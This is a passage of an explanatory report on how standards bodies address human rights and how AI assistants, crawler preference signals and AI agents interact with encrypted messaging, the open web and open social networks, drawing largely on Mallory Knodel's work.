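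The IETF explicitly took no moral position on wiretapping, because its members disagreed and it had no way to detect the morality of an act "on the wire". This limits its decision as a precedent. Engineers could reject wiretapping as bad engineering, but a format for face templates could be secure, efficient and well written. A committee that rejected such a format would have to admit that it objected to what people could do with it.

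### What standards bodies have adopted since

In 2023, OHCHR found that human rights assessments of standards were rare and that nobody systematically monitored the effects of standards after adoption. It also found no standards body with a procedure for challenging a decision on human rights grounds. It recommended mandatory procedures for assessing the effects of standards.

By November 2025, when the ITU published its comparison of standards bodies, several of them had gone further, though mostly through guidance and trials:

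- **ETSI**, the European telecommunications standards body, was preparing a plan to ask at three stages whether a standard might affect human rights: when it approves a project, when the draft is mature, and before publication.
- **IEEE**, an engineers' association that also writes standards, had built up more than a hundred standards on matters such as algorithmic bias and transparency, along with a scheme to certify AI development processes.
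- **The IEC** was considering pilot projects and contributing to HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing the effects of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.
- **The IETF** still required a section on security in every specification but none on human rights. Its engineers had nonetheless worked on a way to counter Bluetooth trackers that abusive partners use to follow people.

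The ITU relied on documents and interviews with the organisations' own staff, who had little reason to understate their progress. Even so, it found limited and largely voluntary follow-up, and little evidence that people used the existing guidance. Some experts still considered human rights "too political" to discuss.

ISO, IEC and the ITU issued the Seoul Statement at a summit on AI standards in December 2025. They promised to account for AI's social effects in their standards and to better understand how standards and human rights affect each other. This is more than most standards bodies would have said a decade earlier, but it falls well short of the mandatory assessments that OHCHR wanted.

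Opponents of such assessments have told OHCHR that standards aren't political, that reviews would slow the work down, and that standards which respect human rights could make products more expensive. The first objection is hard to defend for a standard on bias or facial recognition. The second is more serious, given how late the AI Act's standards already are. ETSI's plan is a sensible response because most projects would need only a few short questions. But engineers would be assessing their own work, so the checks will catch little unless someone with relevant expertise can also see the draft.

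### Knodel's warning about political questions

Knodel supports bringing the public interest into standards work before companies have settled on a design. But in her 2026 essay, she warned that a broader political mandate for standards bodies "risks technocratising inherently social disputes".

Her earlier remark to Hendrix about technocracy came from a similar concern. She had noticed that the United States was withdrawing from many diplomatic forums but staying active in the ITU and the IETF. Countries that could not agree on anything in the UN Security Council were still producing technical standards together. She thought this was worth following, but warned against relying on standards bodies as the only form of diplomacy that still works.

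Human rights assessments could make this problem worse if committees treated a completed assessment as permission to decide anything. In the facial recognition example, engineers can reasonably decide whether to write a format and whether templates from different systems should match. But legislators and courts should decide whether the police may scan a crowd, however carefully a committee has studied the question.

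OHCHR likewise says that governments are still bound by their human rights obligations when they delegate rule-making to standards bodies. It calls for any such delegation to come with free public access to the documents, a real opportunity for everyone affected to take part, and accountability through means such as judicial review. The EU's courts can rule on harmonised standards, but when Corporate Europe Observatory asked the secretariat of the European AI committee for a list of the committee's participants, it got no reply.

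## AI in encrypted messaging and on the open web

Knodel's most detailed work on AI examines how AI assistants in encrypted messaging apps affect end-to-end encryption. Apple, Meta and Samsung added these assistants to their own products without a decision by any standards committee.

In an encrypted group chat, the sender's phone scrambles each message. The company's servers carry only the scrambled version, and each recipient's phone unscrambles it with a secret key stored on that phone. An AI model on the servers can't read the scrambled messages without a key, so it can summarise the chat only if one of the phones sends it readable text.

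Encryption protects a message in transit, but the receiving phone can then send the decrypted text anywhere. Knodel and colleagues see a conflict with encryption's guarantee that outsiders learn nothing about a message, not even whether it contains a particular word, since a summary reveals far more than that.

Popular apps already make exceptions to this rule. For example, an app may let a third party process a link to show a preview of it. Knodel and colleagues tolerate such features if they expose very little and people can turn them off, but an assistant handles too much text to qualify. They also answer the objection that anyone can paste a chat into ChatGPT. Someone who does that makes a deliberate choice, and may be breaking a friend's trust. A built-in assistant is different because the company that promised not to read messages encourages everyone to send them to the assistant.

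### One summary, four designs

Suppose Ana returns to a family group chat with 80 unread messages and asks an AI model to summarize them. Where the model runs determines who else could read the chat.

If the model runs on Ana's phone, nobody new sees the messages. Knodel and colleagues fully accept this design and want companies to use it wherever they can. But phones can only run small models. In early 2025, Apple's on-device model had about three billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), while the largest commercial models could have trillions and needed a data centre. A small model is more likely to get the summary wrong, and a false summary can do some of the same harm as a forged message. Knodel and colleagues give the example of a group member who tricks the feature into misreporting what someone else wrote.

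If the model runs on an ordinary server, the phone sends all 80 messages over a secure connection, but the server must decrypt them before the model can use them. The company can then read or keep them, a hacker can steal them, and a court can order the company to hand them over. Knodel and her colleagues reject this design. In early 2025, Samsung's phones were sending text to the cloud for summaries, and Samsung did not make clear in its public documents what protection, if any, the servers used.

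A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor, meant to hide data even from the machine's operator. Ana's phone encrypts the messages so that only the sealed area can unscramble them. The model processes them there as ordinary text, writes the summary and encrypts it before sending it back. Some of these processors can prove which program they are running, so the phone can reject a machine whose software has been altered. Apple's version, Private Cloud Compute, deletes the messages once it has replied. Apple also records every version of the server software in a public log that nobody can secretly edit.

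Knodel and colleagues consider this a substantial improvement on an ordinary server, but they don't accept it as end-to-end encryption. Encryption depends on a mathematical problem too hard for outsiders to solve, while a sealed processor depends on its manufacturer's design and on everyone who handled it before it reached the data centre. Researchers have repeatedly found ways into such processors, for example by watching how a program uses memory it shares with others, and some of these attacks have no complete fix.

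The contrast is less sharp than it sounds because, as the paper acknowledges, Ana also has to trust the company to write its messaging app honestly. But researchers can take apart an app on their own phones, but not a machine in Apple's data centre. The paper is right that companies should not call the two protections by the same name.

Fully homomorphic encryption would avoid the problem by computing on data that stays encrypted. In a toy version, Ana hides 5 by adding a secret 20 and hides 3 by adding a secret 40. A server adds the results, 25 and 43, and returns 68. Ana subtracts her two secrets and gets the sum, 8, although the server never received the 5 or the 3. Real schemes can also multiply, which is enough in theory to run an entire language model. The company could then summarize a chat without seeing the chat or the summary.

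The authors accept this design in principle, but it was far too expensive when they wrote. They cite an estimate from Zama, a company that develops the technology, of about $5,000 per word for an average-sized model. At that price, a 60-word summary for Ana would cost $300,000. Companies therefore had no practical design that met the authors' standard for tasks too big for a phone.

### How a shared model leaks messages

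Training a model on messages causes a more lasting problem than summarising them. Training adjusts a language model's parameters to predict the next word in a text, and the model sometimes memorises a passage well enough to reproduce it. If Ana's brother once posted the family's alarm code and the company trained a model on the chat, a stranger who typed the start of his sentence might get the code. Attackers can also search for such passages systematically by generating likely ones and testing which the model seems to have been trained on.

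A model trained on encrypted messages can leak them through its answers, even if the training process is encrypted. Knodel and colleagues therefore rule out using encrypted messages to train any model that outsiders can query. They would allow a model that serves only one person, if the company protected it as strongly as the messages. A cheaper option is to use one general model for everyone. Each phone would add relevant messages to its owner's request, and the model would keep nothing afterwards.

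They also consider differential privacy, a method that adds random noise during training so that no single message has much effect on the model. Its strength depends on a number called epsilon (ε). If two sets of training messages differ by only one message, the probability of any particular result can differ between them by a factor of at most e^ε. When ε is 0.1, the difference is at most about 10.5%. When ε is 0, the factor is 1, so the model must turn out the same whether or not Ana's brother posted the code. Only an ε of 0 matches the promise of encryption, but then the model can't learn anything from the messages.

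This argument shows that such training breaks a promise, but not that it would hurt anyone. A model trained with a very small ε might never reveal the alarm code. Still, people chose these apps because outsiders were supposed to learn nothing, and a company that wants to let outsiders learn even a little should have to say so.

### Four recommendations and five rules

The authors make four recommendations, which Knodel and Fábrega repeated for a general audience:

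1. **Training.** Companies should not use encrypted messages to train models that they share among users.
2. **Processing.** AI features should run on the user's own device where possible. If a company uses a server, no outsider may be able to see or use the messages, and the company may use them only to answer that user's request.
3. **Disclosure.** A company should not advertise end-to-end encryption without qualification if outsiders use the content of any conversation by default. An exception in a footnote is not enough.
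4. **Opt-in consent.** Assistants should generally stay off until a user chooses to turn them on.

US law already gives the third recommendation some force. Zoom settled with the Federal Trade Commission after advertising end-to-end encryption that it didn't provide for all calls. The paper describes a subtler problem in WhatsApp. In November 2024, WhatsApp assured users on the screen introducing Meta AI that their "personal messages" stayed encrypted, but it didn't plainly tell them that their messages to the assistant were not.

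Apple soon abandoned the fourth. Apple Intelligence was off by default when it came out in October 2024, but a software update a few months later turned it on by default.

Knodel and Fábrega want regulators to consider making five practices compulsory. Each AI feature would need its own opt-in, users could choose which data it may use, and the settings would be easy to find. Companies would also have to state prominently when a feature protects messages less well than encryption does. They would have to make clear who controls the assistant, because people often treat it as their own.

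The research paper mentions the EU AI Act only in passing. It cites an explanatory clause that names encryption and bringing the algorithm to the data as ways to protect privacy. Processing data on the phone fits that description well, but the clause doesn't require it.

Consent is the weakest part of the proposal. Knodel and her co-authors cite research showing that very few people read privacy policies, and they acknowledge that a company can't practically remove someone's messages from a model it has already trained. In a group chat, one member's consent also exposes what the others wrote. Knodel and her co-authors say that group consent needs careful thought, but they don't say whether everyone must agree. Their article advises people to make sure their contacts aren't inviting bots into sensitive conversations. A better rule would let any member keep the assistant out of the chat.

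### Green's response and later products

The cryptographer Matthew Green praised the paper in *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (2025), though he didn't agree with all of its conclusions. He described end-to-end encryption more narrowly, as a way to deliver messages securely. On this view, uploading a message from a phone after delivery doesn't break the encryption, though it may break the company's promise to users. He called Apple's sealed hardware "a vastly weaker guarantee than encryption", but considered it much better than servers that a company's employees can presumably log into. He also doubted that homomorphic encryption would become practical soon, because the best schemes could handle only tiny models that a phone could run anyway.

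Green's biggest worry was that once people have capable assistants on their phones, a government could demand the right to question those assistants, wherever the model runs. The EU and the UK had been debating laws that would make services scan private messages for illegal content, and much of that scanning would need AI that can understand a conversation. Knodel and colleagues likewise warn that a route built for an assistant could be used to track people. But their test covers how a product works today, so the design they like best, an assistant that runs entirely on the phone, would pass even if a later law could make it report on its owner.

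Companies have since relied heavily on trusted execution environments. When Knodel and Fábrega wrote their article, only Apple had publicly proposed using them for this purpose. In April 2025 Meta announced Private Processing, a similar system for WhatsApp. In June it began using the system to summarise unread messages, with the feature off by default. WhatsApp also introduced a setting that stops people in a chat from using its messages with AI features, which partly addresses the need for group consent. Google announced its own system that November. In December Moxie Marlinspike, who created Signal, launched Confer, a chatbot that also runs in trusted execution environments.

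None of these systems meets the paper's definition of end-to-end encryption, because the model still processes unencrypted text on someone else's machine. But WhatsApp's summaries follow the paper's advice much more closely than the Meta AI assistant did in early 2025. At that time, Meta could train on anything WhatsApp users sent the assistant, and users couldn't opt out.

### What websites can tell crawlers

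Encryption doesn't protect public web pages, so their owners need other ways to control what AI companies do with them. The companies collect pages with crawlers, programs that fetch one page after another. A crawler sends a short label, called a user agent, with each request. A website can publish a file called robots.txt that lists which pages crawlers with particular labels should not fetch. For example, a newspaper could admit a search engine's crawler and ask an AI company's crawler to stay out. But a crawler can send a false label, and obeying the file is voluntary.

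Knodel told Hendrix that until recently a company used the same label for all its bots, whatever their purpose, so a website couldn't tell them apart. That was too broad, because OpenAI was already using different labels for its training and search crawlers in 2024. But she was right that if a company uses a single crawler to collect pages for both search and AI training, a website that blocks it to avoid the training also disappears from the search results.

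Hingle and Knodel (2025), in *Robots.txt Is Having a Moment*, pointed out that a robots.txt file belongs to whoever runs the website, so a musician who posts on a social network usually can't change it. They wanted creators to be able to embed their preferences in images, videos and other files so that these would stay with the work.

AI companies would also find some preferences impossible to follow. *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026), published as RFC 9969, summarises a September 2024 meeting of engineers, publishers and AI companies. A publisher might allow AI training but forbid military uses. But once a general-purpose model has learned from a page, its maker can't remove that page's influence for military customers only. The company would have to leave the page out of training or train a separate model for each set of conditions. Participants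 also complained that publishers had no way to check whether companies followed their preferences.

The IETF's AI Preferences group is working on a common vocabulary for these choices. Its August 2026 draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), defines only two uses that a website can allow or refuse: training AI models that generate content, and search that links back to the original page. If two statements about the same page conflict, the refusal applies.

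Neither category in the draft covers an AI service that reads a page to answer someone's question without training on it, so a newspaper that loses readers to AI answers couldn't use these terms to object. Hingle and Knodel warned in 2025 that when a website stated no preference, AI companies would interpret that however they liked. The 2026 draft records the preference as "unknown" in such cases and still lets each company decide what to do about it.

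The IETF group postponed its deadline from August 2025 to August 2026. According to its meeting notes, a final review ended without consensus, and the chairs then cut disputed terms to get a basic version finished. At the new deadline, the draft still carried a warning that its contents did not reflect consensus.

Even a finished standard would leave compliance to the AI companies. The group's charter, on the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page, excludes enforcement, checks on crawlers' identities and audits of AI training. Another IETF group, Web Bot Auth, began work in 2025 on a way for websites to verify who sent a crawler, but that won't show what the company did with the page.

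Knodel told Hendrix that finer controls would make only "a tiny dent" unless people knew about them and could back them up with norms and regulation. The history of search supports her view. Websites welcomed search crawlers because they brought visitors, so both sides had a reason to respect robots.txt. Participants in the 2024 workshop noted that AI training offers publishers no such benefit and may take visitors away.

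EU regulation has started to provide some of this pressure. The AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting copyright holders' refusals. The code of practice for those companies already includes robots.txt, according to heise online's *Technical measures against the onslaught of AI crawlers*, and the developers of the new vocabulary hope EU legislators will help get it adopted too.

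Some defenders of the open web fear giving preference signals legal backing. Techdirt's *The Free And Open Web Is Under Attack At The IETF* warns that the signals could become binding in some countries and help websites block lawful crawling. Hingle and Knodel share part of this concern. They describe how publishers angry about AI training have demanded that Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive, remove their pages, although researchers use the archive to study censorship and phishing. But publishers are already blocking crawlers because they don't trust AI companies. If publishers could refuse only AI training, and companies had to obey, they would have less reason to block everyone else's crawlers.

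### AI agents on open social networks

In February 2026 Sigal, Knodel and three colleagues considered what happens when AI agents post, choose content and act for people on social networks. They argue that open protocols could help people keep control, because anyone can build on them and users are less tied to one company. They also warn that some existing designs aren't ready. ActivityPub, a W3C standard that connects independently run social networks, assumes that people moderate each server, and large numbers of automated accounts strain that moderation.

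Their most practical idea is to separate the agent from its user's data. People would keep their messages, contacts and preferences in storage they control and give an agent permission to use only what a task requires. If Ana asked an agent to arrange a family dinner, it could look up her free evenings without building a permanent record of her life. Digital credentials could show who is responsible for the agent, and Ana could move its memory to another provider. A proposed protocol they discuss would also set limits on what an agent may do and let its user withdraw permission.

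The paper describes possibilities and doesn't specify a standard. The authors acknowledge that neither open social networks nor public AI (models developed as an alternative to the big commercial ones) has yet found a strong business model.

They also suggest that open social networks could supply training data for public AI models. This would raise the same problem of consent as commercial crawling, since people who post publicly haven't necessarily agreed to have their posts used to train any model, however good its purpose. Hingle and Knodel had seen how sensitive the subject was in 2025, when the social network Bluesky proposed letting users state whether outsiders could use their posts for AI. Some users mistook the proposal for permission to train on their posts and protested.

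Personal storage doesn't fully solve the privacy problem either, because Ana's messages also contain information about her relatives. Project Liberty Institute's *AI, Agency, and Protocols* (2026), which followed a New Delhi workshop on the February paper's themes, notes that such data comes from relationships and asks how people should govern it together. Under the February proposal, Ana could withdraw her agent's access to the family chat, but her brother would have no clear way to do the same for the messages he wrote.
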